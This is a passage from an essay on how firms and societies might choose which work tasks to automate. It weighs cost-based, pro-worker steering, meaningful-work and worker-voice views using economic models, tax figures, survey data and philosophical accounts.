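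If control is a means to profit, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, but they still differ over where the profit comes from. Suppose one program saves a publisher $100 a week by drafting routine stories faster, and another saves $100 a week by scripting interviews so closely that a beginner on lower pay can do them. The publisher has no reason to prefer one over the other. But the first saves labour, while the second mostly moves $100 from reporters to the publisher, unless the experienced reporters move to more useful work. Babbage's admirers assume that they will, and Braverman assumes that they usually won't.

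Researchers need cases in which cost and control favour different choices to tell the two motives apart. The clearest would be a firm that knowingly picks the more expensive of two methods because it is easier to supervise. The historian David Noble argued that American manufacturers did this with machine tools. Cost alone also would not explain it if, among firms with the same wages and access to the same machines, those that had a strike automated sooner, or if firms started with tasks that supervisors can't easily watch. Evidence that firms target tasks where workers earn a wage premium is more ambiguous, because those tasks are also expensive, so the evidence fits both theories.

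Managers' own work is another test of this view. Under the cost rule, a firm should automate scheduling and supervision as soon as a machine does them more cheaply, but managers who want control for themselves should resist. If firms automate supervision as readily as typing, then either cost is the motive or, as Mikamoto believes, the control that matters belongs to owners. To tell which, we would need to know who sets the automated system's goals, and whether they accept a higher cost to keep workers from changing those goals.

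## The view that technology should be steered towards workers

Under the cost rule, firms compare a worker with whichever machine is on sale. Economists who want to steer technology accept that firms pursue profit, but ask why inventors built that machine and not another. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) takes what he calls an intermediate position. He thinks companies and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods, and that governments have often failed at picking winners. But he also thinks market incentives can push invention in the wrong direction, and he suspects that in workplace technology they push it too far towards replacing people.

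### How profit directs invention

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when labour or another input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Acemoglu's theory, known as directed technical change, adds a second force. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, imagines two groups of workers, each with its own kind of machine. Whoever invents a machine earns a profit on every worker who uses it, and the profit from inventing for a group is proportional to

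p^(1/β) × L

Here p is the price of what the group produces, L is the number of people in it, and β is their share of the revenue, between 0 and 1. Inventors are drawn towards groups whose work is scarce, because p is higher, which Acemoglu calls the price effect. They are also drawn towards larger groups, which he calls the market size effect.

The two effects conflict because a group that grows also produces more, which lowers the price of its work. Suppose the number of nurses doubles and β is one half, so that the inventor's profit is proportional to the number of nurses and to the square of the price of their work. Tools for nurses become 62% more profitable if that price falls by 10% (2 × 0.9² = 1.62), but 28% less profitable if it falls by 40% (2 × 0.6² = 0.72). The price falls little when hospitals can easily use nursing in place of other care. So inventors favour the larger group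 if the two kinds of work are easy to substitute, and otherwise the scarcer one.

In the 2023 version of the model, a field can also have increasing returns, so that twice as many scientists produce, say, four times as many inventions. Past advances also make the next ones easier. Scientists then tend to go where others have gone, even if a neglected field would have served society better. An early lead for automation research could last for this reason alone.

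Acemoglu names five ways in which the most profitable direction can differ from the best one.

- Some inventions do damage that nobody pays for, as fossil fuels do. Acemoglu puts automation here too, because wages above what labour costs society reward inventors for saving too much of it.
- Inventors favour products with high markups. The melanoma drug Yervoy went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extends life by about four months.
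- Researchers may pursue what their peers admire. In AI, that is often matching human performance.
- Some inventions widen inequality, and their buyers have no reason to care.
- Inventors may fail to move together to a better approach that none of them would try alone.

He concentrates on unpriced damage and markups because economists can measure them, so a government could correct them without knowing which technology will succeed. He writes that it is much harder to determine objectively whether a research community's enthusiasm is a fad.

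### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but barely lowers costs. A simplified version of their model shows why they worry more about this kind of automation than about automation that lowers costs substantially.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and pays workers $60 billion of it. Machines then take over tasks on which firms were spending $2 billion in wages. If each task keeps the same share of total spending, and the economy has as many workers and as much capital as before, workers' share of output falls from 60% to 58%. The quality of the machines affects how much output grows, but not workers' share of it.

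| | Before | Machines 2% cheaper than the workers | Machines 75% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 billion | $100.04 billion | $102.81 billion |
| Workers' share | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| **Workers' total pay** | **$60 billion** | **$58.02 billion** | **$59.63 billion** |
| Income of capital owners | $40 billion | $42.02 billion | $43.18 billion |

(Output grows by a factor of r^0.02, where r is the old cost of the tasks divided by the new cost. That ratio is 1.02 for the cheaper-by-2% machines and 4 for the others.)

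The so-so machines cost workers almost $2 billion a year, and the good ones cost them less than $0.4 billion. In this economy, the machines would have to be about 82% cheaper than the workers for total pay to hold steady. Over time, cheaper production also attracts investment, which raises pay further.

Self-checkout kiosks are the standard example. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this example ignores any useful work the cashiers do afterwards. That is fair, but the model already includes that work, since its output figures assume that everyone finds another job. If some don't, the result is worse.

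Acemoglu's other example is less convincing. In an interview with MIT's Sloan business school, he cites Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. A defender of market prices could cite the same case, because Tesla paid for its own error and had good reason to correct it. Steering is easier to justify where automation harms others more than it benefits the firm that adopts it.

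### How taxes can favour the machine

Taxes can produce that situation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. More generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment from taxable profit, account for about half of that fall.

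Suppose the newspaper reporter costs the publisher $30 an hour. At a tax rate of 25.5%, $22.35 of that reaches the reporter. If the reporter could do something else worth $22.35 with the hour, the hour costs society that amount, because the tax only moves money from the publisher to the government. A machine that does the same work uses $26 of resources an hour, of which $20 goes to computing, upkeep and wear, and $6 is a return to the people who financed it. The tax on capital applies only to the $6.

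| | Reporter | Machine | Publisher chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | $22.35 | $26.00 | |
| Cost to publisher, taxing labour at 25.5% and equipment at 5% | $30.00 | $26.32 | Machine |
| Cost to publisher, taxing labour at 18.22% and equipment at 26.65% | $27.33 | $28.18 | Reporter |

With the actual taxes, the publisher saves $3.68 an hour by using the machine, while society spends $3.65 more than it needs to. At the rates in the last row, which Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo consider best for the economy as a whole, the publisher keeps the reporter. They estimate that moving to those rates would raise employment by about 4% and welfare by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption.

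If such a reform is out of reach, they propose an automation tax of about 10%, so that a firm would automate a task only if this cut the task's cost by more than that. The tax would stop the machine that is 2% cheaper but not the one that is 75% cheaper. Unlike a general tax on equipment, it would not apply to better machines for tasks that are already automated. These cases would be hard to tell apart, as the researchers admit, according to Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*.

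ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, rejected almost all of the argument, including the comparison of tax rates, and warned that higher taxes on machinery would hurt wages. The dispute depends mostly on how much investment shrinks when governments tax it. If investors could always take their money elsewhere, workers would bear the whole tax, because they would have fewer machines to work with. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo read the evidence as showing that investment responds to taxes about as much as people's willingness to work does, which would justify taxing capital and labour at similar rates. They argue for a lower rate on labour because other problems in the labour market already hold employment down. They also cite a study estimating that workers bear 35% of corporate taxes, which suggests ITIF's worry is partly right.

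### Five kinds of technology

Correcting taxes changes what firms pay for machines in general. In their 2026 essay on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues go further and try to identify which machines are good for workers. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

They illustrate this with three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000.

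The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to show "any kid with a screwdriver" what to do next. Airlines would no longer need trained mechanics, so pay for the work would fall even if airlines hired more people.

The AMT Assistant, a tool for aviation mechanics (AMTs), uses a trained mechanic's photographs, notes and diagnostic data to recommend tests and repairs. It also completes paperwork and generates practice cases. With the tool, mechanics can handle rarer and harder faults, but novices can also do work that airlines used to reserve for experienced mechanics.

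AMT Liftoff helps mechanics retrain to maintain spacecraft, a growing field that has almost no established technicians whom they could displace.

Behind the example are five categories, which the economists mostly illustrate with electricians.

| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
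| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that reads blood oxygen lets a technician do what took a lab and a nurse or doctor | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics bring new wiring to install | Up | Yes |

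A better tool for electricians may or may not leave them better off. Suppose an electrician wires ten rooms a week at $200 each and can wire twelve with the new tool. If every electrician buys the tool and competition pushes the price of wiring a room down to $160, customers gain, but each electrician earns $1,920 a week instead of $2,000.

New tasks avoid this problem because they increase demand for expertise without hurting anyone who already has it. The economists think this is the main reason two centuries of automation have not reduced workers' share of income to almost nothing. British handloom weavers lost about two thirds of their earnings in the early nineteenth century, and workers' share of income recovered only when railways, new industries and offices created new kinds of skilled work.

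Even so, "unambiguously" is too strong. Since 1980, most automation in the United States has displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require far more schooling. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the economists don't count these as new tasks in the full sense because almost anyone can learn them quickly. So a new task helps displaced workers only if it uses scarce expertise that they can acquire.

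The economists' real cases are also less clear than their invented ones. One gig platform in China gave delivery riders with impaired hearing a chatbot that converts speech to text and back, so they could phone customers. These riders caught up with other riders on customer ratings and overtook them on overall performance. The economists count this as pro-worker AI, but the riders gained an ability that their competitors already had. That looks like expertise-levelling, the category the economists call ambiguous.

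### Why the market might not supply them

If pro-worker tools are so useful, firms should be buying them already. Acemoglu and colleagues offer three explanations.

Firms may gain from automation that adds nothing to output. A manager in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members. Where workers earn a wage premium, replacing them also transfers that premium to shareholders, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have evidence that firms target tasks where workers earn one.

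Developers may find it hard to change direction because the leading AI companies already sell automation software, while tools that build up workers' skills may need years of investment. This is an example of the momentum in the 2002 and 2023 models. Johnson told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" because it takes little imagination from managers.

Finally, they argue that the AI community is dominated by an ideology whose highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who expects AGI within a few years has little reason to spend those years building a tool for electricians.

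These explanations don't have equal support. Economists can test for the first, and Acemoglu's earlier framework includes the effect of wage premiums on automation as an unpriced cost. The argument about ideology is among those he set aside in 2023, because outsiders can't easily tell a fad from a promising line of research. The economists' own wording also varies in certainty. In the Brookings version of the essay, these failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues write in the abstract of the working paper that the failures "may lead to underinvestment".

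Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to build machines that imitate people and too little to build machines that extend what people can do. Automating every task known to ancient Greece, he notes, would have left the Greeks without vaccines or aircraft. The title refers to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge machines by whether people could tell them from humans. Brynjolfsson calls imitation a trap because workers whom a machine can replace lose their bargaining power, and with it the means to demand a different course.

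In *Steering Technological Progress* (2025), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reply to defenders of market prices that redistribution is costly and incomplete. The worse it works, they argue, the more a government gains by encouraging inventions that raise demand for labour, especially for low-paid workers. This is a better argument for steering than a general preference for collaboration, because it explains why a government might accept somewhat lower output in return for higher wages.

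### Gans's objection

Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself because it requires a tool both to expand people's abilities and to make their expertise more valuable. Expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, and a tool that expands people's abilities usually makes expertise less scarce and so less valuable.

Gans compares expertise-levelling tools to schooling. Suppose 100 people in a town can read and earn $50 an hour, while the other 900 earn $10. If the town teaches everyone to read and they all then earn $20, total pay rises from $14,000 to $20,000 an hour, but the original readers each lose $30 an hour. By the economists' categories, teaching is an expertise-levelling technology with ambiguous effects, although hardly anyone would say universal schooling was bad for workers. Gans accepts that total pay could also fall, just as breaking up a monopoly can lower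 an industry's total profit.

The economists anticipate some of this. They say a technology can be socially desirable without being pro-worker, and they acknowledge that ride-hailing apps opened driving to people with worse options, even though the apps probably lowered the pay of existing drivers. By their figures, the United States had about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000, earning 67% of the average worker's income, and 780,000 in 2018, earning 55%. Johnson's test for AI is whether it lets people do things no one had done before. That test also resolves part of the paradox, because prices depend on demand as well as scarcity. A tool that creates demand for new work can expand people's abilities and raise their value at the same time.

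This answers Gans's objection about new tasks but not his objection about levelling, which is the one that matters for policy. AMT Liftoff counts as pro-worker only because the economists assume it has almost no incumbents to harm. They expect such tools to be rare, so governments that supported only those would support very few. But the economists also want to relax occupational licensing so that nurses with better tools can do some of what doctors do now. That is expertise-levelling, and Gans points out that doctors are unlikely to see it as pro-worker. A more consistent goal would be to raise the pay of people who earn little, and to say openly that some well-paid experts will lose.

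Gans complains that the essay never clearly identifies what the market misprices. This is unfair to the wider research, because the tax paper identifies labour as mispriced and estimates by how much. But he is right about the essay's nine policy proposals, several of which, such as building AI expertise in government, don't follow from any particular market failure. The measured distortions support changing taxes, and perhaps discouraging marginal automation, much more than they support having officials choose which AI tools developers should build.

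### Where the money goes, and whether AI needs a partner

The case for steering AI in particular also depends on two factual claims. The first is that most effort now goes into automation. The economists' essay presents this as an informal assessment, but according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu told the audience flatly that new tasks are "not the direction that AI is going". He may be right, but data on how people use AI don't show it, since Anthropic classed slightly more Claude conversations as augmentation than as automation. What developers train and test their models to do would be better evidence, and researchers have begun to match benchmarks to occupations.

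The economists also believe that AI works better as a collaborator than on its own, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. They argue that an automated system has to be almost flawless, while a collaborator can be wrong fairly often and still help. Modern AI improvises, so it is useful for advice but risky to leave unsupervised. They also judged in February 2026 that AGI was a distant goal.

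By late 2026 this was hard to defend as a general rule. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, but a machine only has to be better or cheaper than the person it replaces to be worth using.

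The economists concede that some pairs of people and AI do worse than the person or the AI alone. They cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatoq and Malone, 2024), which reviews 106 experiments and finds that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, a human partner will help with fewer tasks as AI improves, unless designers get better at combining the two.

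Collaboration still makes sense where mistakes are costly and checking is slow, as in teaching or much of medicine. A poor lesson plan may do harm for a year before anyone notices, whereas tests can show within minutes whether a program works. Acemoglu and colleagues most want governments to act in these fields, because public money already pays for much of American health care and most schooling.

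New tasks could help workers even if AI became better than people at every existing one, provided that people got the new tasks. In the past they did, because no machine could learn new work, such as installing fibre optics, when that work first appeared. A system that learned new work as quickly as a trainee would weaken the link between new tasks and wages, on which the whole argument depends. Korinek and Stiglitz allow for this in a model where the benefits of steering rise at first as technology lowers the value of labour, but decline past a certain point, after which a government does better to rely more on redistributing income.

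## The view that drudgery should go first and meaningful work should stay

Advocates of meaningful work judge technology by the work it leaves for people, while the economists in the last section judge it mainly by its effect on wages and the demand for expertise. A tool that raises an electrician's pay can still make the job duller. Because these advocates want machines to take the drudgery first, they need to explain what makes work worth keeping.

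### Three accounts of meaningful work

On the subjective account, work is meaningful if it feels meaningful to the person doing it. Developers would then only have to ask people which tasks feel pointless. But people who have never had an interesting job may learn not to want one, and someone can love a worthless task, such as polishing a staff newsletter that nobody reads.

Objective accounts focus on the work itself. In *Meaningful Work* (1982), the philosopher Adina Schwartz objects to jobs that consist entirely of set actions, such as assembly line work and keypunching. Workers in these jobs choose neither the goal nor the method, and other people largely decide the order and pace of their work and even how they move their hands. She argues that a society that respects its members as autonomous must not employ anyone this way.

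Her complaint is about whole jobs rather than individual tasks. A reporter who transcribes for seven hours a week still makes plenty of decisions, while a typist who only transcribes makes almost none. Automating the typing would eliminate the typist's bad job, but giving the typist some of the reporter's fact checking would make it a better one.

The philosopher Andrea Veltman gives another objective account in *Meaningful Work* (2016), arguing that good work also supports virtues such as pride and self-respect and lets people make themselves useful. A further account, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, includes personal ties. It argues that washing dishes for an ageing relative can be quietly meaningful, while washing them all day for low pay is work most people want to escape.

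Some political theorists call meaningful work a basic human need that society should meet. Liberal critics answer that a state acting on this view would favour one idea of the good life over others, such as finding meaning in family or faith and wanting only a decent wage from work.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2010) combines the subjective and objective accounts of meaning. She argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. On this view, work needs to be both valuable and loved by the person doing it to be meaningful.

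Applied to the reporter's scores from the first section, starting with the lowest, the accounts give these orders:

| What makes work meaningful | First to automate | Second |
|---|---|---|
| It feels meaningful | Fact checking | Transcribing |
| It uses skill and judgment | Transcribing | Fact checking |
| It contributes to others | Transcribing | Writing |
| Both attraction and worth (Wolf) | Transcribing | Fact checking |

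Transcribing fails both of Wolf's conditions. Fact checking fails only one, because the reporter dreads it but readers need it. A designer could try to make it less unpleasant, for example with software that only fetches the public records. In the third row, the reporter soon loses a favourite task, which is awkward for anyone who values contribution alone.

Wolf's account also implies that people should stop doing some work instead of automating it. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020) imagine a trader who enjoys arranging illegal arms deals. The work isn't meaningful, even though the trader enjoys it, because the deals do harm. Using a machine to arrange them would make them cheaper, but they would still do harm.

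### Why economists count meaning

Meaning enters the cost rule only if it affects what workers cost or produce, and there is evidence that it does. Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, review studies in which aspects of work other than pay affect satisfaction, productivity and how much people work. They trace meaning to an organisation's mission and to the psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (good ties to other people). They also find that not everyone cares about having a meaningful job.

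In *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, Nikolova and Cnossen (2020) tested the three needs with data from the European Working Conditions Survey. Together the needs explain about 60% of the variation in how meaningful people find their work, while income, benefits and performance pay matter relatively little. Meaning also helps predict how often people miss work, whether they train and when they plan to retire, so making jobs duller may hurt a firm later. Some of the 60% may only reflect temperament, because a cheerful person is likely to rate both the boss and the work highly.

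These surveys cover jobs, but firms automate tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks they knew well. Tasks more exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks scored higher on relationships and in-person contact. If that holds generally, AI will first affect work that people enjoy. But the researchers measured exposure from patents, which do not show what firms will do, and they covered computer tasks, which excludes most of the scrubbing and lifting that people usually mean by drudgery.

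### Graeber's theory of worthless work

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book that a large share of paid work is useless. He called a job "bullshit" if even the person doing it could not justify its existence, and distinguished these jobs from useful ones with bad pay and conditions. Soffia, Wood and Burchell explain in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022) that he blamed an economy in which finance captures wealth instead of producing it. In his account, the powerful spend that wealth on subordinates who add to their prestige, the subordinates hire their own assistants, and student debt pushes graduates into these jobs.

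If Graeber was right, starting with the tasks that cost the most in wages would mean automating a lot of well-paid work that nobody needs. He thought workers were the best judges of whether their jobs were useful, so his theory is easy to test with surveys.

| Survey, all from 2015 | People asked | What they judged | Share calling their job useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, which Graeber relied on | British workers | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
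| Dur and van Lent | More than 27,000 workers in 37 countries | Whether the job is useful to society | 8%, with another 17% unsure |
| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784 employees in the EU | How often they feel they do useful work | 4.8% |
| Walo | 1,811 American workers | How often they feel they do useful work and have a positive impact on society | 19% |

Much of the variation in estimates of how many people think their jobs are useless comes from the wording of the survey question. Dur and van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019) gives a British figure of 10% for the same year in which YouGov found 37%. YouGov asked about contributing to "the world", and a hairdresser may doubt that she does that even if she is sure her customers need her. Graeber raised his estimate above half by adding jobs that support useless jobs. Soffia and colleagues object that people in those supporting jobs who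 thought their work useless would already be among the 37%.

Graeber also thought useless work was growing rapidly, but the share of EU employees who rarely or never felt useful fell from 7.2% in 2005 to 4.8% in 2015. Dur and van Lent found no clear trend, with shares of 12% in 1989, 10% in 1997 and 2005, and 8% in 2015.

Graeber's list of useless occupations was a poor predictor of which workers felt useless in Europe, but a better one in the United States. Among EU employees, 1.3% of legal, social and cultural professionals felt useless, compared with 8.1% of cleaners and 9.7% of refuse workers, whose jobs Graeber considered plainly useful. Soffia and colleagues suspect the feeling comes from bad management and from work that gives people no chance to use their abilities, a condition Marx called alienation.

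In *'Bullshit' After All* (2023), the sociologist Simon Walo compared Americans whose jobs were equally routine, autonomous and well managed. Among them, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their work useless, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. Managers were 1.9 times as likely and office assistants 1.6 times. Walo found no such difference for lawyers.

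Both explanations can be true. A refuse worker may feel useless because of how the employer runs the job, and a salesman because of what he sells. The remedies differ. Cities need refuse collection however the collectors feel, and better management might help the collectors more than a machine would. The surveys give little support to Graeber's claim that half of all work could disappear unnoticed, but even 4.8% of EU employees is millions of people.

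Workers who care about being useful and think they aren't score about half a point lower on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction, and Dur and van Lent found that accounting for pay hardly changed the gap. That suggests wages don't make up for pointless work, though defenders of market prices would expect them to. *The value of meaningful work*, a report from the University of Groningen, does find that people give up pay for meaning, but only among jobs that offer equal chances of self-realisation.

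### The case for automating good jobs too

John Danaher, one of the two philosophers who imagined the arms trader, thinks automating paid work is desirable even where people enjoy it. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that even happy workers' jobs belong to a system that is bad for most people and getting worse, without claiming that those workers are deluded. Employers have arbitrary power over workers, jobs are increasingly insecure, rewards are unequal, and work takes over people's time and thoughts. Each person still has good reason to take a job, so individuals can't fix the system by quitting.

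He also argues that life without paid work could be better, as long as a basic income or something like it distributes what the machines produce. He admits that automation won't stop at unpleasant jobs. Machines may also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which people find meaningful whether or not anyone pays them.

Danaher proposes a life of family, friendship and games. Following the philosopher Bernard Suits, he defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and adds that winning has no wider consequences. People could then practise a craft for its own sake, without a customer or a deadline.

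On Wolf's account this is hard to accept if the value of an activity has to come from its results. A carpenter whose chairs nobody needs can be as skilled as one whose chairs people sit on, but she isn't useful in the same way. Danaher can reply that skill and friendship are valuable in themselves. The more practical objection is that firms can automate a good job this year, while the income that would make its loss welcome depends on a government passing a law. Until that law passes, his argument is a good reason to want the income but a much weaker reason to hurry the automation.

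### The achievement gap

Automation can also take the meaning out of tasks that people still do. Danaher and Nyholm use the example of Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying there was no point in continuing when he could not compete with machines.

They argue that an achievement is greater if

- the result is valuable,
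- the person caused it by more than luck,
- it cost the person effort, time or training, and
- the person did it voluntarily.

Automation can weaken the first three even where people keep their jobs. Some people maintain the machines, as a road crew supports a musician. Others follow the machine's instructions, such as warehouse workers who walk a route an algorithm planned. The few who supervise and design lose the least, though even AlphaGo's programmers did not think of its winning moves.

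A reporter who reads out questions written by software still does the interview, but deserves less credit for what an official reveals. Most definitions would call this augmentation. A rule based only on which tasks people keep would miss the loss of credit.

The argument is weaker against the automation of drudgery. Danaher and Nyholm accept that effort doesn't add to an achievement if the difficulty is arbitrary, and readers don't admire an article more because the reporter typed out the interviews by hand. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the claim that some achievements may disappear from the stronger claim that people may have fewer chances for achievement overall. The weaker claim is easy to accept, but the stronger one depends on what people do with the time they save, since a reporter with a free day could investigate ten school districts instead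 of one. Another reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts the concern about meaningful work but argues that the idea of a "gap" is ambiguous.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest making up for lost achievement with more autonomy, training and camaraderie. They doubt this will help someone much if their remaining job is stapling paper, and an automated workplace also has fewer colleagues.

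### One person's drudgery

Automating the drudgery first is a clear rule only if people agree on which work is drudgery. Suppose ten reporters each check facts for nine hours a week, and six dread it while four enjoy it. A publisher who automates fact checking for everyone takes away work that four people like. The publisher could instead give all 90 hours to those four, at 22.5 hours each, without buying anything. However, a reporter checks her own story faster than a colleague can, and the four may like checking less after 20 hours of it.

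Another answer is to make the tools optional. Each reporter can decide whether to use transcription software, but a newsroom that reorganises around one system makes that choice for all of them. Surveys of the tasks workers would hand over have the same limit, because they show what most workers consider drudgery, which can differ from what an individual worker would choose to hand over.

### What beginners learn from routine work

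A task that is tedious for a veteran can be useful practice for a beginner. A new reporter who transcribes her own interview notices the question she should have asked. If experienced staff decide what counts as drudgery, they may automate the tasks they once learned from.

It is unclear whether AI can replace that practice. Ranjit and colleagues cite research on customer support in which generative AI raised productivity by about 14% on average, while less experienced workers resolved about 35% more problems per hour. These gains are weak evidence of learning, because a beginner can solve a customer's problem by passing on a good suggestion she doesn't understand. A better test of learning would be to take the tool away after some months and compare her with beginners who never had it.

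Employers can also teach in other ways, such as with practice cases like those in the imagined tool for aircraft mechanics. The difficulty is paying for it. Suppose a beginning reporter on $16 an hour takes 3.5 hours to transcribe one recorded hour, which costs $56, while the machine from the earlier example does it for $31. Before the machine existed, the publisher needed the transcript anyway, so the lesson was free. Now the lesson costs $25, and a rival newspaper can hire the reporter once she has learned. Publishers will therefore tend to teach too little this way unless they share the cost, for example through a common apprenticeship scheme.

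### Easy work as rest

Dull tasks can also be a break. Transcribing takes the reporter seven hours a week, and reviewing the machine's transcripts would take 40 minutes. If the publisher fills the time saved with interviews, the reporter goes from 10 hours of interviewing a week to more than 16. The reporter's week may then be worse, even though interviewing is more meaningful than transcribing.

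Danaher and Nyholm see this in ride-hailing. Software finds the customers and plans the route, yet drivers may work longer to earn a decent wage and try harder to please passengers for good ratings. They offer this as a plausible complaint but don't measure it.

Among otherwise similar workers in Dur and van Lent's survey data, those who can work independently score 0.35 points higher on job satisfaction, and those who often find their work stressful score 0.36 points lower. A change that brought a worker both more independence and frequent stress could leave her about as satisfied as before. These are comparisons between different people, though, so they can't show what happens when one person's job changes.

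Employers could give workers the time that automation saves, and the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine lists a shorter working day alongside automation among its long-term solutions. But a publisher who cut the reporter's week by more than six hours at the same weekly pay would spend $42 a week on the machine and get the same work as before. Few publishers would do that unless rested reporters wrote better articles or someone forced the publishers to do it.

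### Cleaning and care

People who write about drudgery rarely do the work they have in mind. Danaher and Nyholm describe building a car from someone else's design as "grunt work", and cleaning and care are often described the same way. But in the EU, only 1.9% of personal care workers rarely or never felt useful, the same share as among business and administration professionals. Cleaners were more likely to feel this way, but more than nine in ten felt useful at least sometimes.

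People can feel useful at work and still want to give up parts of their job. A cleaner can know that a hospital depends on her and still hate scrubbing its floors. The survey question also does not cover physical strain, such as sore backs. Praise for the dignity of such work can become an excuse for leaving it hard and badly paid. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine warns that celebrating the purpose in nearly all work can hide the harm that work does to the people who do it.

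The rule would work better if it applied to tasks within these jobs. A hoist can lift a frail man out of bed and spare the carer's back while she still talks to him. A machine that also did the talking might save the care home more money, but it would take away what may be the best part of her job and of his morning. Managers can't tell from a job title which tasks are drudgery and which are meaningful, so a care home following the rule would have to go through the working day with its carers.

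## The view that affected workers should share in the decision

Advocates of worker voice think affected workers should help decide which tasks to automate, whereas defenders of market prices, economists who want to steer technology and advocates of meaningful work each have a rule for choosing the tasks. If the carers in a care home choose a machine that talks to residents as well as lifting them, an advocate of meaningful work will think they chose badly. An advocate of worker voice may agree, but still thinks the carers should have had a share in the decision.

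### From an email to a veto

A "say" can mean very different amounts of power. Suppose a publisher wants software to take over fact checking.

| Rung | What happens at the newspaper | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | The publisher tells reporters when the software will start | Publisher |
| Being consulted | The publisher asks for objections before buying | Publisher |
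| Joining in design | Reporters and developers work out together which checks the software does | Usually the publisher, but the reporters have already shaped the software |
| Codetermination | A board that includes elected reporters votes on the purchase | Whoever has more votes |
| Veto | The publisher can't buy without the reporters' consent | Either side can stop it |

Many workers have no say in the decision to automate. *A blessing or a burden* (2025), a study of a robot in a church, cites research by the EU agency Eurofound in which top managers alone decided to adopt robots.

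Workers can be informed of a decision and still have very little say in it. Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* describes how Epic Systems emailed its employees an agreement to settle pay claims by private arbitration. Anyone who kept working counted as having accepted it.

*AI Starts with Workers*, by the British finance union Aegis, calls for a law requiring employers to consult recognised unions before they introduce new technology. In the 1970s, Scandinavian unions and researchers went beyond consultation and began designing workplace technology together.

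The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* describes the top two levels of worker participation. In large German companies, workers and shareholders have equal numbers of board seats. The chairman, who always represents the shareholders, breaks ties, except in steel and mining, where a neutral arbiter does. In many European countries, employees elect works councils that can veto certain decisions, such as those on personnel planning.

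A higher level of participation does not always give workers more influence. Reporters who join the design of software early can change it, while a veto over the finished software only lets them stop it. At the lower levels, *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of user interface designers, warns of "participation washing", in which firms consult workers who have no organisation that could make the firm listen.

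### What workers know about a task

Reporters know things about fact checking that aren't in any job description. For example, a reporter may know that a certain county clerk posts corrections a week late, and phone him before trusting the public record. The O*NET job database doesn't list that call, and the publisher may not know about it. If software checks only the public record, the newspaper will print mistakes the clerk hasn't yet corrected.

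Workers in jobs that need little schooling have such knowledge too. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites research on French refuse collectors who made their work more efficient by discussing how to do it.

But workers need a reason to share what they know, and Taylor's machinists had none. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that few employees would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them, yet firms now train AI on their own experts' work. A reporter who expects to lose her job to the software has good reason not to mention the clerk.

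The argument from knowledge supports giving workers more than consultation. Workers will speak freely if they trust the firm not to use their answers against them, and a promise is easier to trust if they can enforce it. But an enforceable job guarantee might work as well as a vote.

### Private government

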